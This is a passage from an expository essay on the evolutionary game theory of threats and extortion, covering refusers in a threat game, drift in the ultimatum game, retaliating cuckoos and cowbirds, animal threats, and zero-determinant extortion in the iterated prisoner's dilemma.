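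The essay leaves open how a threatener would choose the size of its demand. Applying the two thresholds to Alice's button gives a partial answer:

| Alice's demand | Share of refusers that makes the threat unprofitable | Chance of punishment above which Bob does better to yield |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 67% | 10% |
| $9,000 | 95% | 90% |

Targets have little reason to resist a small demand, but a few refusals make it unprofitable, because Alice has to spend $500 to punish each target who refuses. A large demand remains profitable even if most targets refuse, but it gives them more reason to refuse. The essay treats a demand for $9,000 as unreasonable because paying would be almost as bad as the punishment. But if Alice were certain to press the button, Bob would still save $1,000 by paying. An agent whose threats are completely reliable can therefore demand nearly everything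 its target stands to lose.

Some of the essay's proposals against extortion would lower the number of refusers needed. Holding wealth in forms useless to a threatener, such as an education, reduces what a threat can bring in. If agents share many of each other's values, hurting a target also hurts the threatener, which raises k. The prospect of a counterthreat also raises k. The essay's example is the Cold War, when neither superpower could sensibly have demanded money from the other under threat of nuclear attack.

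### Drift in the ultimatum game

Evolutionary game theorists have studied a closely related problem in the ultimatum game, where a responder that rejects a low offer gives up money. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) ask whether such responders can still survive when people learn by trial and error.

They analyze a simplified version in which the proposer can offer an even split, giving each player 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. If the responder rejects the low offer, both get nothing. This is a threat game with d = 1, h = 2 and k = 2, because, compared with the even split, the responder loses 1 by accepting a low offer and each player loses 2 if it is rejected. Low offers stop being profitable once a third of responders reject them, since d/(d + k) is 1/3. Apart from this threshold and the speed of change, the equations are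 the same as those for m and r above, although here proposers and responders form separate populations.

Gale and colleagues point out that the simplified game also has the structure of Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a competitor decides whether to enter a market and the established store decides whether to fight it at a loss. Entering corresponds to making a low offer, and fighting corresponds to rejecting it. The store's threat to fight keeps competitors out, although the store would not want to carry it out. When h is greater than d, the refuser in the threat game is in much the same position, because it has committed itself to a response it would regret if tested.

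Without outside disturbances, a population in which no one makes low offers and more than a third of responders would reject them tends to stay that way. A few proposers may try a low offer, but they do badly and stop before many responders have changed. As in the threat game, though, each such episode moves some responders toward accepting.

Gale and colleagues therefore add noise by having a small fraction of agents in each population mislearn and play at random. Noisy proposers make low offers, which penalizes responders who reject them. Noisy responders reject half of the low offers, which keeps some rejecters in the population. Rejection survives only if the responders are at least about 5.8 times as noisy as the proposers. Between 41% and 50% of responders then reject low offers, more than the third required.

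In a fuller version, players divide 40 units, proposers can offer any whole number of them, and each responder has a minimum offer it will accept. Gale and colleagues started their simulations with every strategy equally common. When responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, the usual offer settled at 9. It settled at 7 when the two were equally noisy, and fell to 1 when responders were a hundred times less noisy than proposers. In the runs that ended at 1, offers first stayed at 7 or 9 for a while, so a population can look protected for some time before it loses that protection.

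Gale and colleagues assume that agents pay less attention when less is at stake, which is a reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers when offers are low. A responder then has little to gain from getting its answer right, whereas a proposer may lose a good deal by misjudging what responders will accept. With noise that varied in this way, the usual offer was 9 for all sixteen combinations of settings they tried.

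This argument helps refusers less in the threat game. A target that rarely meets a threatener also has little reason to get its answer right, so targets might well be noisy. But if confused targets refuse half the time, noise pulls the share of refusers toward one half, and deterrence in this game requires two thirds. Gale and colleagues describe the same failure in their game. If the proposer's payoff from a successful low offer rises from 3 to 5, three fifths of responders must reject low offers to deter them, and rejection dies out however noisy the responders are. It can survive only if confused responders reject more often than they accept. In the threat game, confused targets that refuse half the time can protect a population only if punishing costs the threatener more than the demand is worth (k > d). Otherwise, protection depends on what agents do by default when they have learned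 nothing about threats.

### Objections to the drift results

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the 1995 model's results come mostly from the noise itself. The noise introduces all strategies equally often, including very generous offers and very high minimums, so it pulls the averages up toward the middle of the range. When they let strategies change only in small steps up or down from their current values, which removes most of this bias, offers and minimums stayed lower. Their example needed a mutation rate of 0.75 to reach levels like those that random replacement produced at a rate of 0.15.

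Akdeniz and van Veelen also compare such models with people's behavior in laboratory experiments. If rejecting low offers brings no benefit and only noise sustains it, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and higher minimums should be progressively rarer. The experiments do not show this pattern. They conclude that something must reward people for rejecting low offers. For instance, proposers may offer less to those they know will accept less.

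Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, finds that the 1995 results do not hold up when random events in finite populations are taken into account. He also finds that the models produce fairly equal divisions only if they assume unreasonably large differences between how fast proposers and responders learn. Gale and colleagues themselves expected random shocks to eventually move a population to the outcome in which responders accept anything, but they thought this would take too long to matter for experiments with people. It may happen sooner where generations are short and populations are small.

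These objections make it unlikely that drift alone will keep enough refusers in a population. They don't apply where refusing leaves an agent better off than giving in, as it does when threats are unreliable or a backup brings h below d.

### What the game leaves out

The most important thing the threat game leaves out is probably a way for threateners to recognize refusers in advance. Skyrms (2014) notes in *Fairness and commitment* that a responder who could announce a binding minimum before the ultimatum would take over the bargaining advantage. He recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all human life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone. Refusers have a similar problem, because their commitment deters nobody until after they have suffered for it. If threateners could recognize refusers and leave them alone, refusers would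 keep the benefit of their refusal.

Meetings are also random, so a refuser's losses help yielders as much as they help other refusers. In his discussion of the social contract, Skyrms stresses that cooperators can prosper if they mostly meet each other, as copies of one program may do. There are also no fines for making threats. Fines would reduce the number of refusers needed.

Refusers in the game don't strike back at the agents that punish them. If they did, and each punisher lost a further 3, a threatener would lose 4 instead of 1 when a threat failed, and refusers could deter threats while making up only a third of the population. But striking back would presumably reduce the refuser's own payoff too, and put it even further behind the yielders.

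Finally, every agent in the model is equally likely to get the chance to threaten, so agents that both threaten and yield recover as much as they pay. A small supplier that depends on a large one may never get that chance. If yielding still costs it less than being cut off, it will keep paying without recovering the money.

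## Animals that punish refusal

In nature, often only one side can threaten, whereas in the threat game any agent may get the chance. Brood parasites, such as cuckoos and cowbirds, lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Some hosts throw foreign eggs out, but most hosts of the brown-headed cowbird keep eggs that look nothing like their own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the parasite returns to check on its egg and destroys the nest if the egg is gone, so hosts do better to keep it. This explanation became known as the mafia hypothesis.

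Punishing a host for rejecting an egg can work only if a host that accepts the egg still raises some young of its own. The chicks of great spotted cuckoos and cowbirds grow up alongside the host's, but common cuckoo chicks push the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, which leaves the host nothing to protect.

### Field experiments

Between 1990 and 1992, Manuel Soler and his colleagues tested in southern Spain whether great spotted cuckoos destroy the nests of magpies that reject their eggs. *Bullies of the Bird World* (Kuznik, 1997) reports that they removed cuckoo eggs from 29 magpie nests and left them in 28 others. Sixteen of the 29 nests were later completely destroyed, compared with three of the 28. Crows had ravaged another of the 29, so cuckoos were not the only possible cause. Researchers looked for similar behavior in Israel and Japan but did not find it.

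Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, studied prothonotary warblers nesting in boxes in Illinois. They mounted the boxes on greased poles so that predators other than cowbirds could rarely reach them. For several years they left all cowbird eggs in place, and about 95% of the nests succeeded. When they removed the cowbird eggs from 50 nests in 2002, only 60% of those nests succeeded. They then ran an experiment with 182 nests, varying the width of the entrance to control whether cowbirds could get in.

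| Treatment | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds can return | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds can return | 32 | 6% |
| No cowbird egg laid, cowbirds can enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out from the start | 16 | 0% |

Cowbirds almost certainly destroyed the nests, since no nest was lost when they could not get in. Nests without the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept it. The cowbirds seem to have gained from the destruction. Of 20 warblers that nested again after an attack, 85% received another cowbird egg, compared with 36% of other nests at the time.

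The warblers in this population do not reject cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs themselves. The experiment shows that warblers would be worse off if they rejected the eggs, but it does not show that they accept them out of fear of punishment.

Data on dark-eyed juncos in Virginia do not suggest that cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed. Between 1990 and 2012, researchers removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests during other work. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) reports that these nests were more successful than 46 nests in which the cowbird egg remained. Only five of the 46 produced any young juncos, so a junco that accepted the egg had little left to lose. Cowbirds had reached the area only in the 1960s. Turner and colleagues suggest that cowbirds may retaliate only in certain places,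 or that only certain females may do so.

### Hosts that learn from punishment

Destroying a nest cannot bring back the rejected egg, so it was not obvious how retaliation could evolve. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) shows that retaliation can benefit parasites if hosts change their behavior after an attack. In the paper's simpler model, non-retaliating parasites move on to another host if their egg is rejected, while retaliating parasites destroy the nest, wait for the host to lay again and add another egg. Like the silent extortioner, retaliating parasites count as threateners although they announce nothing.

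There are three types of host. Accepters keep the first foreign egg. Rejecters never keep one. Conditional accepters reject the first egg but accept the next one if the parasite has destroyed their nest.

In the main example, a host lays five eggs and loses one when a parasite visits. The host loses the equivalent of another egg if it raises the parasite's chick, and the same amount if it has to lay again. A host that rejects a retaliating parasite twice loses everything.

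| Host's offspring | Non-retaliating parasite | Retaliating parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Accepter | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional accepter | 4 | 2 |
| Rejecter | 4 | 0 |

Conditional accepters raise as many young as rejecters against non-retaliating parasites and more against retaliating ones, so selection removes rejecters whenever any parasites retaliate. An accepter always raises 3 young, and a conditional accepter raises 4 − 2p on average, where p is the probability that the parasite will retaliate. Accepting at once is therefore better if p is above one half. This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk again, the ratio of the 1 young lost by accepting at once to the 2 lost by accepting after punishment.

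A non-retaliating parasite lays 20 eggs in a season, while a retaliating one lays 18 because watching and destroying nests takes effort. If a share y of hosts are accepters and the rest are conditional accepters, the non-retaliating parasite has 20y eggs accepted. The retaliating parasite gets one egg accepted by every host it visits, but it needs one egg for an accepter and two for a conditional accepter, an average of 2 − y eggs per host. It therefore has 18/(2 − y) eggs accepted.

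If no host accepts at once, retaliating yields 9 accepted eggs and not retaliating yields none. If every host accepts at once, retaliating yields 18 and not retaliating yields 20. The two strategies yield the same number when about 68% of hosts accept at once.

Retaliation benefits the parasite only because some hosts give in after punishment. Suppose half the hosts were accepters and half were rejecters. A non-retaliating parasite would have 10 of its 20 eggs accepted. A retaliating one would have only 6 of its 18 accepted, because it would waste a second egg on every rejecter. Retaliation does worse in any mixture of only these two types. A host that gives in after one attack saves part of its own brood, but it also rewards the parasite for attacking.

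A population of rejecters would defeat both types of parasite, but it is just as vulnerable to drift as a population of non-threatening refusers. When no parasite retaliates, conditional accepters can spread by chance, which makes retaliation advantageous.

### The cycle

Suppose that few parasites retaliate at first. The populations then go through four stages:

1. Conditional accepters spread, because rejecting the first egg usually goes unpunished.
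2. Retaliating parasites spread, because conditional accepters give in after an attack.
3. Accepters spread, because rejecting the first egg now usually leads to an attack.
4. Non-retaliating parasites spread, because most hosts accept without an attack and retaliation is no longer worth its cost.

Hosts can then reject the first egg again without much risk, and the cycle starts over.

In the example, the proportions stay constant when 68% of hosts are accepters and 59% of parasites retaliate. Each retaliating parasite visits fewer nests than a non-retaliating one, so a foreign egg that a host finds is equally likely to have come from either type.

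This equilibrium is unstable because retaliating parasites visit more nests when more hosts accept at once. Each visits 18 nests if all hosts accept at once, but only 9 if none do, since it then uses two eggs on each. More visits raise the probability that any given egg comes from a retaliating parasite, which makes accepting at once even more attractive. A small shift among the hosts therefore reinforces itself, and the swings around the equilibrium grow. If retaliating parasites always visited the same number of nests, the populations would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

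The swings eventually become so wide that each type nearly disappears in turn. In a finite population, some types would probably die out. If retaliating parasites died out, hosts could safely reject eggs again, at least until mutation or migration brought retaliation back.

Retaliating parasites would be more common at equilibrium if retaliation reduced their egg-laying further. If they could lay only 10 eggs instead of 18, their share would rise from 59% to 77%, while the share of accepters would fall from 68% to 29%. Hosts do equally well by accepting or rejecting the first egg only if half of the foreign eggs they find come from retaliating parasites. When each retaliating parasite visits fewer nests, it takes more of them to lay that half.

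Abou Chakra and colleagues also simulated 50 parasites and 1,000 hosts with many more possible strategies. Parasites could lay several eggs in a nest, return without punishing the host, or punish it without returning. Similar cycles appeared. Almost all the parasites that punished hosts also returned, which fits the explanation that punishment benefits a parasite through the next egg it lays. Parasites that did only one or the other stayed rare.

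### Parasites that destroy nests anyway

The cowbirds in Illinois also destroyed a fifth of the nests in which they had not laid. Biologists call this farming. A parasite that finds a nest too late to lay in it destroys the clutch so that the host starts again. Farming complicates the field evidence because a parasite that destroyed a nest may not have been responding to a rejection. *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo Toward the Silver‐Eared Mesia* (2026) describes cuckoos that removed chicks from nests without eating them, which makes hunger an unlikely motive.

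In an earlier model that included farming, the best strategy for hosts was always to reject foreign eggs. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, attribute this result to the assumption that retaliating parasites are no more likely than others to return to the same host. Punishment cannot get a second egg accepted if the parasite does not return. In the 2016 model, retaliating parasites do return, and hosts again evolve to accept eggs for part of the cycle.

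Farming gives hosts no reason to accept a parasite's egg. A farmer destroys the nest before laying, regardless of how the host would treat the egg, and does not punish rejection afterward. Hosts therefore do best to reject farmers' eggs, as they do those of non-retaliating parasites. If farmers can lay at least as many eggs as non-retaliating parasites, farmers replace them, and the cycle runs between farmers and retaliating parasites. Otherwise, farmers disappear and the original cycle remains.

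In the 2016 model, rejection can also harm the host, which may fail to recognize the foreign egg or break one of its own. The cycle occurs only if rejection harms the host less than raising the parasite's chick does. Otherwise hosts accept the egg even when nobody threatens them, and retaliation disappears because it has no purpose. Acceptance alone therefore doesn't show that hosts are responding to a threat.

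### When peaceful parasites return

Non-retaliating parasites spread in the model when more than about two thirds of hosts accept foreign eggs. Threateners then become rarer because their threats have worked so well that continuing them wastes effort. The hosts are no better off, because an accepter raises 3 young whichever type of parasite visits it. They benefit only when they start to reject eggs, and this soon brings retaliation back.

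The non-retaliating parasites do well at this stage because they make the same demand as the threateners, laying eggs in other birds' nests, and benefit from the fear the threateners created. But a non-threatening agent in the threat game gains nothing when others yield. The bird model therefore gives little reason to expect agents to survive if they neither threaten nor take what others give up under threat.

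Even the return of non-retaliating parasites depends on retaliation reducing the number of eggs a parasite lays when no host needs punishing. If retaliators could also lay 20 eggs, they would do at least as well as non-retaliators in every mixture of accepters and conditional accepters. Non-retaliators could then return only by drift, once all hosts were accepters.

*An offer you cannot refuse* (Restif, 2013) models a case in which a threatener loses nothing until it carries out its threat. A microbe infects a host, which may activate its immune defences. If the host does, the microbe can become more harmful, which helps it spread before the host clears the infection. If the microbe becomes at least twice as deadly after activation, hosts evolve never to activate their defences. Hosts and microbes can then settle into a stable state with no immune response and relatively mild infections.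 For some parameter values, there is a second stable state in which hosts activate their defences quickly, and the starting point determines which state the hosts and microbes reach.

When the host never mounts an immune response, selection no longer acts on how harmful the microbe would become if the host resisted. The microbe might therefore lose its ability to retaliate through drift while the host continues to tolerate it. Restif does not model such drift, but it would correspond to the spread of bluffers among threatening yielders.

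### Why some animal threats work

A threat that works is hard to observe because the animal making it doesn't have to carry it out. In *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, Cant (2010) recommends that researchers deliberately break the rules to see what happens, as Hoover and Robinson did by removing eggs.

Coral gobies are small fish that live in groups with a strict order of size. Only the largest fish breed, and each of the others stays noticeably smaller than the one above it. Evictions are rare in nature, so the size differences might only reflect how much food each fish gets. To test this, Marian Wong and her colleagues paired fish of different sizes in the laboratory. The bigger fish tolerated the smaller one when the difference was large, but drove it out when the difference was less than the minimum found in natural groups. In a second experiment, subordinates stopped eating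 as they approached the size at which they would risk eviction.

Female banded mongooses also evict one another, but the threat of eviction does not stop subordinates from breeding. In *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010) report 31 episodes in Uganda in which older females drove out a total of 186 others. Pregnant females were more likely to be evicted, and evictions were most likely when there were many females in the group. Yet subordinates were no less likely to breed at those times.

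Cant explains such differences by three factors. The first is impact, or how much the target loses if the threat is carried out. An evicted goby has almost nowhere to go, since adults do not move between groups, and it cannot shrink to make up for having grown too large. An evicted mongoose can often recover. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined, 25 had lost their litters before they were readmitted, but readmitted females were as likely to be pregnant in the next breeding attempt as before.

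Accuracy is how reliably punishment falls on those who break the rule. A goby only has to watch the fish directly below it in rank. Mongooses evict several females at once, including many that are not pregnant. Suppose a subordinate gains 1 from breeding and loses 3 if evicted. If breeders are always evicted and others never are, it does better not to breed. If 80% of breeders and 60% of the others are evicted, breeding raises the risk by only 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.6, so it does better to breed. The threat fails despite the high eviction rate because not breeding gives so little protection.

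The third factor, perception, is what each side knows about the threat and its consequences. Animals can learn this by trial and error or from signals. But a threatener gains by exaggerating its willingness to act, so a signal is believable only if sending it has some drawback for the sender. A target may also gain by staying ignorant. Dominant *Polistes* wasps rarely leave the nest, so they may not know what alternatives their subordinates have, and threats to leave may not influence them.

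In *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, Cant and Young (2013) use similar reasoning to suggest that threats settle conflicts over reproduction more often among females than among males. Females invest more in each offspring, so losing one harms them more, and they find it harder to hide that they are breeding.

The cowbirds in Illinois meet these standards fairly well. When a cowbird egg is rejected, the warbler often loses its brood, and nests that keep the egg are nearly always safe. It is less certain whether warblers could learn the connection, because a host sees only that its nest has been destroyed, and cowbirds also destroy some nests where they have not laid.

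### Leaving, evicting and attacking

Cant distinguishes three kinds of threat in animal groups: to leave, to evict and to attack. Reef fish that visit cleaner fish to have parasites removed swim away if the cleaner bites them instead. In laboratory tests, cleaners learned to feed more cooperatively when experimenters withdrew their feeding plates in response to cheating. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female marks a challenger with a chemical that makes other workers seize and hold her.

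Carrying out most of these threats benefits the threatener, unlike in the threat game. A goby that evicts a growing subordinate gets rid of a rival that might otherwise evict it. Cant notes that Schelling would have called these warnings, and doubts that animals can often commit themselves to punishments that bring them no benefit. An agent that leaves or evicts others only when this serves its own interests can therefore be non-threatening and still restrain those around it. But if a partner's demand still leaves the agent better off than it would be alone, the partner has no reason to believe the agent will leave.

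Retaliating cuckoos fall between the two cases. Destroying a nest takes effort and brings no immediate benefit, but it benefits the cuckoo later if the host lays again and accepts the next cuckoo egg. If the host will never accept one, the cuckoo would do better to move on, and by continuing to punish that host it carries out a true threat at a loss.

### Threats to harm oneself

Relatives can also threaten each other by putting themselves at risk. Zahavi suggested that nestlings might get more food this way, because parents lose offspring if the nestlings come to harm. *Kin Blackmail as a Coercive Route to Altruism* (Kennedy and Radford, 2020) extends the idea to other relatives.

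Natural selection can favor helping a relative if what the helper gives up, c, is less than the benefit to the relative, b, multiplied by their relatedness, r. If the relative will also lose L unless it gets help, the condition becomes c < r(b + L). For full siblings, r is one half, so if b is 2, selection can favor helping when c is below 1. If the sibling also commits itself to losing 4 when refused, selection can favor helping when c is below 3.

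The threatener must be able to make this commitment credible, because it would lose 4 itself, while its sibling would lose the equivalent of only 2. The threat does not work against a stranger, who loses nothing when the threatener is harmed.

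## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A retaliating cuckoo has to destroy a nest to punish its host, but two agents that deal with each other many times can punish with less effort, by ceasing to cooperate. The usual model of such dealings is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can secure an unfair share of the gains regardless of what the other player does. Theorists had studied the game for decades on the assumption that no such strategy existed.

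### Strategies that remember one round

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, in this order: both players cooperated, only the player itself did, only the other did, or neither did. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and always cooperating is (1, 1, 1, 1). The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1) is called win-stay, lose-shift because it repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or a 0. A player's score is its average payoff per round over a very long game.

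Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory does not help against a memory-one strategy, because any longer-memory strategy gets the same score as some memory-one strategy would. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove a similar result for the player trying to control the scores. If that player can enforce a relation between the two expected scores by remembering the whole game, it can also do so by remembering only the other player's last move and its own last probability of cooperating.

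### Enforcing a relation between the scores

Press and Dyson found strategies that let one player keep the two scores in a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. They named these zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero. Some of them let the player set the other player's score to a chosen value between 1 and 3, but none let the player set their own score.

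An extortion strategy enforces the relation

s − 1 = χ(t − 1),

where s is the extortioner's score, t is the other player's, and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1. Since players who always defect get 1, s − 1 and t − 1 are the surpluses that the two players gain from cooperation.

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a simple proof that this is possible. Suppose the extortioner wants a surplus three times the other player's (χ = 3). After each round, it subtracts three times the other player's surplus in that round from its own. The result is positive if the extortioner got more than it was demanding and negative if it got less. To set its probability of cooperating in the next round, it starts from 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected, then adds a small fraction of the result, here 1/26.

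| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Other's payoff | Own surplus minus 3 × other's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the increases and decreases in the extortioner's probability of cooperating must cancel out, because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0. The amounts in the fourth column must therefore average zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the other player's. Any fraction up to 1/13 would enforce the same relation.

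The other player scores highest by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so it scores (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator scores 21/11, or about 1.91. For an extortion factor of χ, the extortioner scores (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the cooperator scores (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, the extortioner's score approaches 13/3 and the cooperator's falls toward 1, so the cooperator has less reason to keep cooperating.

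If the game may end after any round, it must last long enough on average for the extortioner to correct deviations from the relation. By Dimou and McAvoy's formula, a factor of 3 requires an average of at least 3.25 rounds. A factor of 1.1 requires at least 27, because with a smaller factor the extortioner must keep the scores closer together. A player can guarantee exactly equal scores, as tit-for-tat does, only if the game never ends.

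### How far extortion resembles a threat

An extortioner's rule contains both a demand and a penalty, though the extortioner announces neither. The demand is that the other player keep cooperating even though the extortioner sometimes defects, and the penalty for stopping is that the extortioner cooperates less. If the other player always defects, both end up with 1 point per round, whereas the extortioner could have had 3 by cooperating on equal terms.

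Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game. A target that understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate, at a loss to both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its factor. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not revise it. A target that only adjusts its play to raise its own score, without reasoning about the extortioner, tends to give in. In ten numerical trials with χ = 5, such targets always ended up cooperating fully, and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Real opponents' responses vary more. *Outlearning extortioners* studies strategies that resist extortion, while *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion beat generosity in long games against people who knew they were playing a computer.

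To compare extortion with the threat game, we can measure gains and losses against the score of 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. With χ = 3, a target that yields loses 12/11, or about 1.1. If it refuses, it and the extortioner both lose 2. Tit-for-tat counts as a refuser because its matches with an extortioner end in permanent mutual defection. In a population of only constant cooperators and tit-for-tat players, everyone scores 3. A rare extortioner scores 8/11 more than this against a cooperator and 2 less against a tit-for-tat player, so it averages less than 3 once more than 4/15 of the population, about 27%, plays tit-for-tat. As in the threat game, selection does not keep the share of refusers above this threshold.

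Extortion differs from the threat game in two ways. First, an extortioner that answers defection with defection gets 1 instead of 0 in that round and loses only the chance of restoring cooperation, whereas a threatener loses k every time it punishes. Second, the target scores 1.91 by yielding and would score 1 if neither player ever cooperated, so if the baseline is no cooperation, the extortioner is making a poor offer rather than a threat.

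### Extortioners among cooperators

The scores for χ = 3 determine what happens when extortioners and constant cooperators meet at random in a population. Two extortioners soon defect in the same round and never cooperate again, so each scores 1.

| | against an extortioner | against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Score of an extortioner | 1 | 41/11 ≈ 3.73 |
| Score of a constant cooperator | 21/11 ≈ 1.91 | 3 |

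A lone extortioner among cooperators scores 3.73 where they score 3, so it can invade. A lone cooperator among extortioners scores 1.91 where they score 1, so it can invade too. If x is the share of extortioners, the two types do equally well when

x + (41/11)(1 − x) = (21/11)x + 3(1 − x),

which gives x = 4/9. Below that share, extortioners do better than cooperators, and above it they do worse, as with Hawks and Doves. At the balance everyone scores about 2.5, less than the 3 of a population of cooperators. The balance shifts with the extortion factor, since the share of extortioners is (2χ − 2)/(2χ + 3). With χ = 10, they make up 78% of the population and everyone scores about 1.7.

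So an agent that always cooperates, even with those who exploit it, can persist alongside extortioners. But constant defectors can invade this mixture. They score 5 against cooperators and 1 against extortioners, for an average of 3.2, while the cooperators and extortioners average 2.5. As the defectors spread, the cooperators disappear. The remaining extortioners and defectors all score 1.

### Large populations

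Extortioners do much worse against agents that respond to defection. The next table gives scores for the same χ = 3 strategy. The generous strategy in the last row is (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), which always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

| Opponent | Its score against the extortioner | Extortioner's score against it | Its score against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
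| Constant cooperator | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |
| Constant defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| Generous strategy | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its opponent. But it can invade a population only if it scores more against the residents than they score against each other, and among these opponents it does so only against constant cooperators. Win-stay, lose-shift players lose every match against the extortioner, yet in a large population they do better than extortioners at any mixture of the two. They score 3 against each other, while extortioners score 2.36 against them, and they score 1.45 against extortioners, who score 1 against each other.

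Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, tested this point with the zero-determinant strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to a score of 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match, scoring about 2.45 to 2. But in the replicator dynamics it died out from every starting share they tried between 10% and 90%. They then simulated 1,024 agents, each of which played eight others chosen at random, and replaced 0.1% of the population at every step. The average outcome over 40 runs was much the same, even when the zero-determinant strategy started with 60% of the population.

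When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate, the coercive strategy also lost to a lenient cooperator that it would have beaten without mutation. It lost because a small change to one of its four probabilities destroys the relation it enforces, so a population of coercive agents soon contains many mutants that no longer control anyone's score.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners were never the most common type but could still change the course of evolution. In their version of the game, a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so mutual cooperation yields 2 each and mutual defection yields 0. Agents compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and tended to copy the more successful. When only constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift were available, the population spent most of its time defecting, because a few win-stay, lose-shift players among many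 defectors do badly. Adding an extortion strategy with χ = 2 helped win-stay, lose-shift. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can become common by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift players can then invade.

Whether win-stay, lose-shift succeeds in the end depends on the payoffs. It resists defectors only if twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeds the sum of the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual defection. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's version it does, by 4 to 3. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6. A rare defector then earns as much as the residents do, and selection favors defectors once there are a few of them.

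### Very small populations

Suppose a single newcomer joins N − 1 extortioners. When an extortioner plays the newcomer, it earns χ times the newcomer's surplus. Each agent plays N − 1 matches. The newcomer earns a surplus in all of them, but an extortioner earns one only against the newcomer. The newcomer therefore does better than the extortioners if N − 1 is greater than χ. For χ = 3, this takes at least five agents in total. With four, the newcomer and the extortioners earn the same on average. With two or three, the extortioners stay ahead of any newcomer that cooperates with them enough to earn a surplus.

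Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give an example with χ = 100 in which two agents play win-stay, lose-shift and three extort. The extortioners get an average payoff of 0.57 and the others 0.51. In an infinite population with the same shares, the extortioners average 0.45 and the others 0.81. The results differ because agents cannot play against themselves. In the group of five, each extortioner meets only two other extortioners, so it spends half its matches exploiting the win-stay, lose-shift players.

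They also let mutants adopt any memory-one strategy at random and followed ten million mutations at each population size. Extortion was more common than expected by chance only in populations of up to about ten agents. Average payoffs rose with population size as strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift took over.

### Two populations that evolve at different speeds

If extortioners belong to one population and their targets to another, as with hosts and parasites or buyers and sellers, extortioners never meet each other. This removes their main weakness. But once the targets have learned to cooperate, an extortioner can earn more by always defecting. If the extortioners' population switches to defection, the targets stop cooperating and both sides end up with nothing.

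Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts, small organisms living inside it. All hosts and symbionts cooperated at first. When they evolved at the same speed, both sides moved toward constant defection. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they gained in the short run by exploiting the hosts. But each group of symbionts adapted quickly to its own host, so hosts that extorted soon had cooperative symbionts and left more offspring. In the long run, the hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts', and the hosts earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

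Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. Slow evolution acts as a commitment here, because the hosts cannot change fast enough to exploit the cooperation they have brought about. The figures come from typical runs with one choice of settings, so the tenfold advantage is only an illustration. The reasoning should also apply to threats if one population always threatens and the other always responds. The responders that adapt fastest learn to yield, so the threateners don't get the chance to learn that punishing lowers their own payoff. Non-threatening agents would persist, but they would keep little of what they produce.

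### Generous strategies

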